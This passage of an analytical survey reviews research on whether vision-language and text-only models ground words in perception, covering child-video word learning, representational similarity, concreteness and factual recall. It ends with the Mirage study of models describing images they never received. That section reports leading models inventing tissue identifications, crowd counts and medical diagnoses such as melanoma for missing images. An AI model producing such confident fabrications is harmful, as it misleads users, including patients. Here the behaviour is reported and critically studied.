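In this first experiment, the "scene" is itself text, so learning which scene token goes with which speech token is like matching the words of two languages. Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese dictionary, could also discover that one character predicts another without finding out what either stands for. Wu and colleagues accept that one can read these experiments as a study of symbol binding, or how a model connects symbols with each other. They started with two sets of tokens so that they would know exactly what is in each scene and could swap one object for another.

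The researchers repeated the experiment with Visual Dialog, a dataset in which people ask and answer questions about photographs. DINOv2, an image encoder trained only on images, turned each photograph into patch vectors. CLIP would have been a worse choice because its training on captions had already fitted its image vectors to words. The patch vectors went into a new 12-layer Transformer without a projector. An image generator made the mismatched scenes by repainting the region the object had occupied.

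As with text, the gain rose steadily and R² peaked early and then declined, but the effect was smaller. A head now counted as an aggregate head only if it drew at least 70 percent of its image saliency from patches inside the object's box. At 300,000 steps, removing about 34 such heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while removing the same number of random heads raised it to 8.11. At 20,000 steps, both removals had the same effect on surprisal, so the special role of these heads developed later in training.

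This is better evidence of grounding than the first experiment, because the image vectors contained no trace of language and next-word prediction alone connected them with nouns. It also comes close to what Coelho Mollo and Millière ask for, a state that helps the model predict and that training strengthens as it does so. The connection is weak, however. The number of aggregate heads accounts for no more than a quarter of the differences in gain between words. A surprisal of 7.69 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 2,200, even though the questions were as direct as "what is it?", but an answer can also begin with "a" or "it's", which lowers the noun's probability. All the test words were nouns, so the study doesn't show how a model learns "left of".

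Wu and colleagues examined LLaVA-1.5-7B as a case study and found the same pattern in many of its attention heads, which drew on an object's patches just before the object's name. They did not remove these heads to test their effect, so the evidence shows only that the pattern exists. They point out that the CLIP encoder brings language into the visual tokens from the start, and that information about an object may sit in tokens elsewhere in the image. A causal test would have to deal with both problems, and would take a lot of computation because there are hundreds of visual tokens.

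### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

A child has to find what a word refers to in a cluttered room, often while the adult is talking about something else, and without the notes that pick out the relevant objects and events in CHILDES. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested how much a simple learner could pick up under these conditions. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 percent of his waking hours and yielded 600,000 frames paired with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

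The model is contrastive and works much like CLIP. Its image encoder first learned from the boy's video without any words. The language encoder gives each word a vector and averages the vectors of an utterance. Training treated frames and utterances from the same moment as matching pairs. In the test, the model received a word such as "ball" and had to choose the right picture out of four, as toddlers do in laboratory studies. One set of pictures came from the boy's videos and covered 22 concepts. Another set, not taken from the videos, showed 64 kinds of objects on a white background.

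| Model | Frames from the boy's videos | New objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% |
| Trained with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Trained with a random, frozen image encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| Trained on the boy's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million web pairs | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The shuffled version saw the same frames and utterances but learned nothing about which went together, so the model's success depends on words coinciding with what was in view. On images of the boy's own surroundings, the model nearly matches CLIP, partly because CLIP does badly there. Some of the categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous in a home video. Much of what the child-trained model learned was how things like balls and cars look in one household, and with clean pictures it scores above 50 percent on only 16 of the 64 concepts, while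 CLIP makes almost no mistakes.

The model wrongly connected "hand" with pictures of sand, because adults said the word mainly when the boy was playing with sand. Hands and sand appeared together so reliably that nothing in the data separated them. A child who felt an adult touch their hand would have had more evidence of what the word meant. Vong and colleagues also mapped which parts of a frame contributed most to its match with a word. For "ball" and "car" these were often the object itself, while for "cat" and "paper" they were sometimes elsewhere in the frame.

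Some psychologists have long thought that children need built-in assumptions to learn words, such as that different words have different meanings, because a word like "ball" could otherwise refer to almost anything. Vong and colleagues show that a network without such assumptions can learn a fair number of nouns from a child's experience. They do not claim that children learn this way, and they list several differences. The model is trained on still frames, which probably makes verbs harder for it to learn, and on transcripts, in which someone has already marked the word boundaries. It is also trained on the same recordings many times. It learns passively but benefits from the boy's actions, because he turned his head toward whatever interested him.

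The language encoder also ignores word order, because it averages word vectors. "The cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup" contain the same words, so the encoder gives them exactly the same vector, and the model could not learn to tell them apart however much video it trained on.

### Three children and a single pass

The first study used only one child, who may be a special case, and took its training and test frames from the same videos. Vong and Lake (2026) addressed both points in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*. They used automatic speech recognition to transcribe about 500 hours of recordings from three children, including the boy in the first study. On the original 22 concepts, a model trained only on the boy's videos that were not used for the test scored 57.1 percent, and one trained on the test's source videos scored 56.9 percent, so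 overlap does not explain the earlier result. Training on all of the boy's recordings, about 3.5 times as much data as in the first study, raised accuracy only to 63.2 percent.

To compare the children, Vong and Lake built new tests with 41 categories from each child's videos. The best models scored 51 percent for the first boy, 49 for the second and 43 for the girl. They also did better than chance on images from the other children's homes. On objects against a white background, they scored 36 to 37 percent after training on the first boy's data but only 28 to 30 percent after training on the other two children's, not far above the chance level of 25. Results for all three children therefore support the findings that such a model can learn nouns from one child's recordings and that the words transfer poorly to unfamiliar pictures.

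The girl's videos contain many conversations between her parents that have nothing to do with what is in view. To measure how often speech matches the scene, Vong and Lake had CLIP score how well frames and utterances match, and counted the pairs above a threshold. There were 9,320 for the first boy, 3,514 for the second and 3,223 for the girl. They suggest that this number drives a model's success. The scores follow the same order as the counts, but the gaps don't match very well. The first boy has more than twice as many good pairs as the second, but the model trained on his videos scores only two points higher. The second boy and the girl have almost equal counts, but their models' scores are six points apart.

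Two other projects try to reduce the mismatch between speech and view. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) point out that the learner knows neither when the named object appears nor where it is in the frame. Their model, BabyMind, receives outlines of candidate objects from a separate tool, follows them over a short stretch of video around each utterance, and matches the utterance to the whole set. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points over the 2024 model on a 15-category version of the test. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) filters the data instead. Its training set keeps only clips that pass quality checks and whose speech and video match well enough according to X-CLIP, a relative of CLIP for video, which leaves 138 of 478 hours. The filter makes learning easier, but a child has no web-trained network to select utterances, so success on the filtered data is weaker evidence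 of what can be learned from a child's experience.

The sharpest criticism has been of the repeated passes through the data. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that this repetition undermines any conclusion about human learning. The 2024 method goes through the shuffled recordings up to 400 times, whereas a child experiences each event once. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a model on the first boy's recordings in the order he experienced them. With a single pass and very little replay, the 2024 method stayed close to chance. Their own system, BabyCL, reached about 43 percent, compared with about 57 percent for training with repetition. BabyCL divides the stream into events of roughly three minutes, learns from the video as well as from its pairing with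 speech, and stores earlier material to train on again.

The reply only partly answers Bowers, because the system can store up to 60 percent of the recordings and revisits them many times. When Jiang and colleagues cut the store of video frames to 12 percent, accuracy fell to about 38 percent, one percentage point above that of a simpler method that replays old pairs.

They also tried short phrases. Given a frame and a choice between phrases such as "wash cup" and "fill cup", BabyCL picked the right one 61 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A harder test, Baby Winoground, pairs a frame with an edited version of it and offers two phrases, one for each picture. BabyCL matched both pictures correctly in 12.9 percent of cases and the model with repeated training in 11.5 percent. Both scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing, though Jiang and colleagues see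 BabyCL's small lead as a sign of more stable associations. BabyCL chose correctly for 59.7 percent of the original frames and 41.4 percent of the edited ones. Together, these figures imply that it chose the same phrase for both pictures in about three-quarters of cases. The picture therefore had little influence on its choice between such phrases, even though the model can pick out the boy's ball from three other things.

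### Learning a new word from eight examples

Children sometimes pick up a word after hearing it once or twice, which psychologists call fast mapping. In *World-to-Words*, Ma, Pan and Chai (2023) tested whether a model learns new words faster if its earlier training has explicitly tied words to objects. They trained a model, OctoBERT, on captioned photographs with boxes marking what each phrase refers to. The model learned to fill in missing words and draw boxes, and a grounding objective also trained it to connect each word with the right object. They trained a second version without that objective, then trained it further on the same data to learn the connection.

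For each test item the model has to supply a missing word and also draw a box around its referent. The reason for asking for both is a photograph with two boats, a small yellow one and a large white one. A model may correctly supply "boat" in the phrase about the yellow boat while relying on the white one. The score is grounded perplexity:

$$\log \text{G-PPL}(w)=-\log P(w\mid\text{image},\text{caption})-\log \text{IoU}$$

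IoU, or intersection over union, is the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap, divided by the area they cover together. If the model gives "boat" a probability of 0.5 and the IoU is 0.5, the score is 0.69 + 0.69, or about 1.39. Lower scores are better. A box that misses the object entirely makes the score infinite, whatever probability the model gives the word.

On familiar words, OctoBERT got both the word and the box right 47.0 percent of the time, compared with 28.9 percent for the version without the grounding objective. Nearly all of the difference came from placing the boxes, since the two versions guessed the word correctly about equally often (66.9 and 63.9 percent). OctoBERT had a better combined score after 10,000 training steps than the other version had after 100,000.

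Ma and colleagues had also held back from training every photograph whose caption contained one of 31 words, among them "elephant" and "pizza". Shown a picture with the caption "Three men seated on a ... in a small village", OctoBERT filled the gap with "animal" and drew its box around the elephant. Across the held-out words, it found the right region 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for familiar words, but supplied the missing word only 4.2 percent of the time. The picture and the rest of the caption were evidently enough to find the object, so a correct box doesn't prove that a model knows the word for the object.

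The model then received a few captioned photographs for each new word, this time without boxes. After eight examples of "pizza", its log grounded perplexity fell from 10.70 to 1.47, while that of the version trained without the grounding objective fell from 9.59 to 2.21. With 24 examples, the two were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.25. For this word, explicit practice in connecting words with objects helped mainly when the model had few examples.

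The held-out words were not entirely new to OctoBERT, because its text encoder came from RoBERTa, a language model whose training text had included all of them. RoBERTa filled in 23.1 percent of them correctly without any image. OctoBERT's 4.2 percent suggests that training on captions without these words had taught it not to produce them. Some of the fast learning may therefore have come from recovering words that the model could already use in a sentence, in which case the eight photographs had to add only what a pizza looks like.

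## Comparisons between what models learn from images and what they learn from text

A model can learn some of what a pizza looks like from text, because people write that pizzas are round and flat. To find out what images add to a model's knowledge of a word, researchers first have to estimate how much the model can learn about appearances from text alone.

### Color words learned from text

Color suits these comparisons because psychologists have measured which colors look alike to people. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compares such measurements with the vectors for color words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models that learned only from text. The color space it uses, CIELAB, has three dimensions: lightness, a scale between red and green, and a scale between blue and yellow. The models' vectors have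 about a thousand dimensions, none labeled "redness", so a color's coordinates cannot be compared directly with a word's vector.

Representational similarity analysis avoids the problem by comparing relations within each space. Take a cup, a bowl and a dog, with these invented similarities:

| Pair | Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and bowl | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cup and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
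| Bowl and dog | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both models rate the cup and the bowl as the most similar pair, but they disagree about which of the two is more like a dog. Ranking the pairs against each other takes three comparisons, and the models agree on two. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons:

$$\tau=\frac{2-1}{3}\approx 0.33$$

A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

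Abdou and colleagues used data in which 51 people had named each of 330 color samples. They averaged the samples that shared a name, which gave a point in color space for each of the 18 most common color words, and therefore 153 pairs of words. They took the words' vectors from sentences on the web. BERT's best layer reached a tau of 0.26, meaning that about 63 percent of the comparisons agreed, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colors among the words, no significant correlation remained. Simpler methods also capture much of this structure. FastText, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and counts of which words occur near each other scored up to 0.17.

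The agreement is coarse: in both spaces "violet" was close to "purple" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "black", but the order within such groups did not consistently match. Warm colors matched better than cool ones. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched worse, presumably because these phrases contain little information about how anything looks. People can also learn about color from language. Abdou and colleagues cite evidence that people born blind know a good deal about which colors are similar.

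A second test provides weaker evidence, although its result looks more impressive. The researchers trained a linear map from word vectors to color coordinates, and it explained about three-quarters more of the variation than a map trained on shuffled colors. However, the input for each color sample was an average of the vectors for the names people had given it. With only 18 words and about a thousand dimensions, a linear map can match each word to its color even if the word vectors are arranged arbitrarily. This may be why the plain counts did nearly as well on this test as the language models.

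### Attaching an image encoder to a text-only model

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected an image encoder to GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, through a single linear layer. They trained only that layer, using captioned images. They reasoned that if the two models organize concepts in similar ways, a linear layer should be enough for GPT-J to describe a picture.

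The three image encoders differed in how much their training relied on language. CLIP learned from full captions, NF-ResNet50 from category labels, and BEIT only from images, by filling in masked parts. With CLIP or NF-ResNet50, the system wrote captions and answered questions about as well as systems in which more than the connection between the image encoder and the language model was trained. BEIT conveyed visual properties, such as whether an animal is large or small, as well as the other two, but it was much worse at conveying the exact category, such as whether the animal was a hippo or an elephant. Its mistakes were sometimes close in meaning to the right answer.

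BEIT is the most informative of the three encoders because its training involved no words. Its results suggest that models can learn similar broad distinctions from images and text independently, while finer categories depend more on language. The encoders also differed in their number of visual tokens, from 2 to 196, and Merullo and colleagues did not control for this. They add that GPT-J can add details that may not be in the image, such as mentioning a sandcastle once it has recognized a beach.

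The success of a linear map is also limited evidence for a shared structure, for the same reason as in the color study. CLIP's vectors here had 3,072 dimensions, and a linear map can send that many independent directions wherever training requires. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) found further reason for caution in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, where they connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. They trained only the projector, a nonlinear network with 50 million parameters. The system correctly answered 56.8 percent of the hard exam questions in MMMU-Pro with the images and 42.3 percent without them, so the connection worked.

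Lee and colleagues then looked for the stage at which the contents of the picture become identifiable. A linear probe could already separate objects from their background in the projector's output, with a score of 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's 78 layers raised that score by at most 0.03. They conclude that the encoder and the projector supply the concepts and that the language model translates them into its own vocabulary. If so, GLM-5.2 needs a usable place for "dog" in its vector space, but it need not have learned from text what dogs look like.

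### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents such similarities as part of a general trend. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between things more similarly. It attributes this to both kinds of model converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal reality.

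Their measure uses a collection of captioned images. The vision model receives the images and the language model receives the captions. For each item, the researchers find the k nearest neighbors in each model's space and record the share that the two sets have in common. In the example above with k = 1, the cup and the bowl are each other's nearest neighbors in both models, but the dog's nearest neighbor is the cup in the vision model and the bowl in the language model. The neighbors match for two of the three items, so the score is 0.67.

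The trend depends on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to a million and found that the advantage of more capable language models became much weaker. The overlap between neighbors was only about 1 percent, though still well above chance. A small collection might contain just two pictures of dogs, which will be neighbors in any reasonable model. A million items include thousands of dogs, and neighbors overlap only if the models place the same dogs closest together. The paper concludes that the models' representations match only partially and coarsely, and have not converged. The color words showed a similar pattern.

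*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports a more favorable result, finding that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained vision and language models can match each other better than the vision and language halves of a model trained to align the two, but they remain far less alike than two vision models or two language models. The study also warns that a model's depth and width can distort these similarity scores. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that the structure shared by vision and language models reflects fine distinctions in human judgments.

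Even language models do not always match each other closely. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map from the word vectors of Kimi, the model family their encoder came from, to those of Qwen3. The map's error was between 77 and 89 percent of the error from predicting nothing. However, these vectors enter the first layer, so later layers may be more alike.

For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds the direction inside a model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly aligned these directions between language and vision models. Adding a word's rotated direction from a text-only model to some of a vision-language model's visual tokens made the model report the corresponding object, but only in the part of the image where the direction was added. This is causal evidence that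 a direction learned from text can substitute for visual input. However, the backbone of a vision-language model usually starts out as a text model, so the result may partly reflect similarity between two language models.

### Why similar geometry is not yet reference

In most of these studies, a person tells the program which text goes with which color or image. Abdou and colleagues knew which colors people call "red", and Huh and colleagues knew which caption belonged to which picture. The scores show that the arrangement of the text is similar to that of the colors or images once someone has matched the items. A model that has only the text isn't given these matches, so it has no guide to which color is red.

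In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match words to images without any known pairs. They searched for the assignment that made the distances between words agree best with the distances between images, and for many sets of categories this recovered correct matches. They also developed a way to select sets that were likely to match well. With the cup, the bowl and the dog, the procedure would match the dog correctly but swap the other two. The cup is closer to the dog than the bowl is in the vision model, but the bowl is closer in the language model, so matching the cup to the word "bowl" makes the two orders agree perfectly.

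Better models might remove that error, but they would not remove one that comes from symmetry. If the dog were equally similar to the cup and the bowl in both models, swapping the words "cup" and "bowl" would leave every similarity unchanged. The mirror world in which people use "left" for our right has the same kind of symmetry. Even a perfect match therefore does not establish what a word refers to.

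The match between text and images probably arises because people wrote about colors they had seen, so it is good evidence that information about appearances reaches a model through text. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this would still leave open whether training gave the model's internal states the function of carrying that information. Conceptual-role theorists, who locate meaning mainly in relations among concepts, can take the match as more direct evidence of meaning.

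### Concrete and abstract words

A direct way to measure what images add is to compare a language model with a version also trained on images. If images matter, the two models should differ more on concrete words such as "apple" than on abstract ones such as "justice". Abdou and colleagues made a preliminary comparison of this kind for color words and found no major difference between text-only models and two early vision-language models, VisualBERT and VideoBERT.

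In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) report that images do affect what models learn. They compared Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) with the Llama 3.2 vision models built on them (11 and 90 billion), giving every model only text. They scored questions from seven benchmarks by the average concreteness of their words, using human ratings of 40,000 English words. They also measured how tightly words of similar concreteness cluster in a two-dimensional plot of the models' vectors, and how widely each word spreads its attention over the rest of the text. Psychologists have found that people rely more on context for abstract words, so a human-like model should spread its attention less for concrete ones. Finally, they asked the two larger models to rate the concreteness of words.

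| Measure | 8B text | 11B vision | 70B text | 90B vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 68.0% | 77.5% | 78.8% | 85.5% |
| Scatter of the most concrete words (lower is tighter) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Correlation between concreteness and spread of attention | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Divergence from human ratings (lower is closer) | not tested | not tested | 10.1 | 9.4 |

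The vision models did better on every measure, and their lead in accuracy was largest on the most concrete questions. Roy and colleagues conclude that learning from images gives a model a more human-like sense of concreteness.

The way Meta built these models makes that conclusion doubtful. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company added new layers that feed image information into the language model, and trained them without changing the language model's weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same method. Meta did this so that the vision models would keep the text models' abilities and could replace them directly. Without an image, the added layers contribute nothing, so the 11-billion-parameter model should answer much as the 8-billion-parameter model does. The 9.5-point gain therefore more likely comes from another difference between the tests than from anything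 the model learned from images. Meta is less explicit about the later chat tuning, which could have affected the concreteness ratings because those came from chat-tuned versions.

The smaller text model's score on PIQA also suggests a problem with the testing. PIQA consists of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, and the model scored 35.3 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, possibly because it didn't give its answers in the expected form. PIQA made up 8 percent of the questions but accounted for about 31 percent of the difference in accuracy between the smaller pair of models. If its questions are among the more concrete ones, as their subject suggests, they could also help explain why the vision model's lead grew with concreteness. The ratings have a different problem, because the prompt asked for scores from 1 to 7 while the human ratings run from 1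 to 5.

Roy and colleagues suggest repeating the study with the Qwen models. That would be a fairer test, because training on images changes the language backbone of a model such as Qwen3-VL.

### Facts about something named or shown

A vision-language model also has to connect what is in an image with facts it has learned. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) asked models for facts about things that were either named in the question or only shown in an image. A model might have to identify the country where Machu Picchu is, or the country where a photograph was taken. Three sets of questions covered everyday objects and animals, dishes, and landmarks. A fourth used handwritten digits, which the model had to add to or multiply by another number.

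A wrong answer about a photograph could simply mean that the model did not recognize the place or had never learned the fact. Ashok and colleagues therefore selected questions separately for each model. They kept a question only if the model could identify the subject from the picture and could answer correctly given both the picture and the name. They also dropped questions that the model could answer from the wording alone, with a black, white or random image in place of the photograph. This left an average of 792 questions per model and dataset.

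The seven models were three versions of LLaVA, two of InstructBLIP, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On average, they answered 84.7 percent of the questions correctly when the text named the subject and the image was uninformative, but 42.1 percent when the photograph alone identified the subject. For the digits, accuracy fell from 98.7 to 31.3 percent, although the models had recognized every digit. The gap was also wide in the GPT models, and larger models within a family did slightly better at most.

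The selection of questions probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. The models had answered the named version of each question correctly once, with the picture present, so an easy wording helped the named condition more. Removing questions that a model could guess without the photograph lowered only the score for photographs. But lucky guesses are rare in arithmetic, and the digits showed the largest drop.

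To see what goes wrong, Ashok and colleagues examined the internal states of LLaVA with a Vicuna-7B backbone. When the model answered correctly from a photograph, the right option usually gained probability in layers 15 to 25, where earlier research had located the recall of facts. When the model failed, its eventual answer gained probability later, and its internal states differed more from those it had when given both the picture and the name. This suggests that recognition had not produced a strong enough signal early enough to trigger recall of the fact.

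The failures are easy to detect from inside. Linear probes on layer 20 predicted whether the model would fail, and did better than a method based on how improbable the model found its own answer:

| Dataset | Always guessing the more common outcome | Improbability of the answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 81.5% | 55.0% | 99.3% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 64.0% | 65.0% | 98.1% |
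| Dishes | 66.5% | 67.7% | 94.6% |
| Landmarks | 52.8% | 68.3% | 92.6% |
| OKVQA | 51.3% | 60.2% | 64.3% |

OKVQA is an existing set of questions about pictures that require outside knowledge. Ashok and colleagues did not filter these questions as they did the others, so a wrong answer can have many causes, and the probe was much less accurate. It was still of some practical use. With a probe trained on the objects, dishes and landmarks, the model answered 66.6 percent of the OKVQA questions with an error rate of 39.2 percent, compared with 58.0 percent and an error rate of 42.1 percent using the method based on improbability.

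If Roy and colleagues were right, vision-language models would have sharper representations of concrete words than text-only models, but would often fail to recall what they know about something when shown a picture of it. The evidence for such failures is much better than the evidence for sharper representations. The failures also fit what Lee and colleagues found in GLM-5.2. When the tokens entered the language model, the average visual token and the average word token had a cosine similarity of just 0.02. The similarity had risen to 0.46 at layer 12 and to 0.91 at layer 77. If LLaVA's visual tokens also take many layers to resemble word tokens, they may do so too late for the layers that recall facts to use them. Nobody has tested this explanation by intervening on the tokens.

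Ashok and colleagues suggest training the projector on factual questions about the things in an image as well as on captions. Another remedy is to have the model name what it sees before it answers, so that the subject is also given in text. They object that this takes extra computation, and that a description of a crowded scene may leave out the object the question is about. Their test required an immediate answer, so it does not measure how well a model would do if it first wrote "This is Machu Picchu".

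## Tests that remove the image or make it contradict expectations

Before comparing photographs with names, Ashok and colleagues dropped every question that a model could answer from its wording alone. Many benchmarks for vision-language models still contain such questions. To find out how much these questions matter, researchers can remove the image and measure how much accuracy remains. They can also alter the image so that the answer the text suggests is wrong.

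### Answers about images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models questions about images without attaching any images. Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and license plates. GPT-5 answered kidney when asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed structures that supposedly identified the tissue. Gemini-3-Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asadi and colleagues call this behavior the mirage effect.

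The mirage rate is the share of responses that GPT-5 judged to neither mention a missing image nor express uncertainty. Averaged over the categories, it was above 60 percent for the leading models. Most reached 90 to 100 percent when the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, as benchmark prompts often do. The models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" seemed to remove this advantage.

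The rate also includes some answers that don't describe an image. For example, if a model is asked what language a newspaper is in and replies only "Spanish", the judge counts a mirage. A bigger limitation is that Phantom-0 tests only whether a model detects that an image is missing, so a model could fail completely and still make full use of every image it receives.

The failure is still dangerous because images sometimes don't upload. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini-3-Pro that they had attached an image, without attaching one, and asked for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but the model diagnosed diseases much more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photo of a mole failed to upload, the patient could receive an urgent and baseless warning.

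### How much accuracy remains without the images

The same team then removed the images from six established benchmarks. Three test general understanding of images and video (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME), and three are medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The models were Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts stayed the same and did not mention that anything was missing. For each model and benchmark, the mirage score is

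$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times 100\%$$

On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* concludes that the images contributed only the remaining 20 to 30 percent of the models' performance.

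That conclusion does not follow, partly because the ratio includes correct guesses. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of four-option questions correctly with the images and 60 percent without them. Its mirage score is 75 percent, but it would get 25 percent of the questions right by guessing at random. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives (60 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 64 percent. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, whose 430 questions all have yes-or-no answers. A model that scored 70 percent with the images and guessed at random without them would still get a mirage score of about 71 percent.

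Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks, which makes the correction possible. Chance is 20 percent on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options per question, and 25 percent on MMMU-Pro, which has four.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Score after subtracting chance |
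|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
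| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The correction lowers the average of these nine scores from 63 to 47 percent. The text evidently contains many clues, since every model beats chance by at least 12 points without images. But the counts contradict one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy was 32.1 percent on MicroVQA and 37.9 percent on MedXpertQA-MM, and adding them raised it by 36.7 and 39.9 points. On all three benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro was the best of the three models with images and the worst without them.

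Even a corrected score does not measure how much a model relies on an image when it has one. Suppose the cup is left of the plate in most of a benchmark's photographs. A model can then do well without the photographs by always answering "left". When given a photograph, it may still answer "left" by default or it may use what the picture shows, and the answer will usually be the same. A high score without images therefore shows that the benchmark is weak, as are some tests that ask models to match captions with images. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

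The gain in accuracy from adding images is more informative. If accuracy rises by 37 points, the images must have changed the outcome on at least 37 percent of the questions. They may also have mattered on questions where the text suggested the same answer.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer a benchmark's questions from the text alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The model received none of the X-rays. On held-out test questions, it did better than all the leading vision-language models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10 percent. The model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have learned the answers before this training.

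The comparison is unfair to the radiologists, who had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. The small model had learned which answers tend to be right in ReXVQA, and it could not have read a real X-ray. Its success shows that a high score on ReXVQA is not enough to establish that a model can interpret X-rays, though it does not show that the larger models ignored the images.

The small model also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own, so a convincing description of visual details is poor evidence that a model used an image. A better test of whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer is to change that reasoning, for instance by randomizing the coordinates in it.

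### Finding and removing the guessable questions

To find questions that need no image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro when told to guess. With that instruction, it did worse in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

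They infer that the model has two ways of working. When told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the text. Otherwise, it responds as if there were an image and uses subtler clues. But the instruction also told the model to rely on its knowledge and write down its reason, and either request could have changed its answers. Small changes in wording can affect these tests, since even naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images. Whatever the explanation, a designer who asks a model to guess will overlook some questions that it can answer without the image.

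Asadi and colleagues' own filter, B-Clean, leaves out that instruction. It runs every model being compared without images and deletes any question that at least one answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, the filter deleted 77 percent of the questions in MicroVQA, 74 percent in MedXpertQA-MM and 75 percent in MMMU-Pro.

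Many of these deletions may be due to luck. If the text contained no clues and the three models guessed independently, at least one would get a five-option question right 49 percent of the time and a four-option question 58 percent of the time. So the filter deletes many questions that do need an image, and it deletes more with each model added to the comparison. Asadi and colleagues therefore say the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part.

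The paper's best evidence that models use images also comes from the filtered results. On the 428 remaining questions of MMMU-Pro, the three models scored between 67 and 73 percent with the images, although none had answered any of these questions correctly without them. On the 240 remaining questions of MicroVQA, they scored between 15 and 23 percent, about the same as guessing. The images helped little there, perhaps because the filter left mainly the hardest questions.

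The paper emphasizes that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places. The two models were only 0.4 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM before filtering and 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro after filtering, so the swaps may be due to chance.

### Two proposed kinds of mirage

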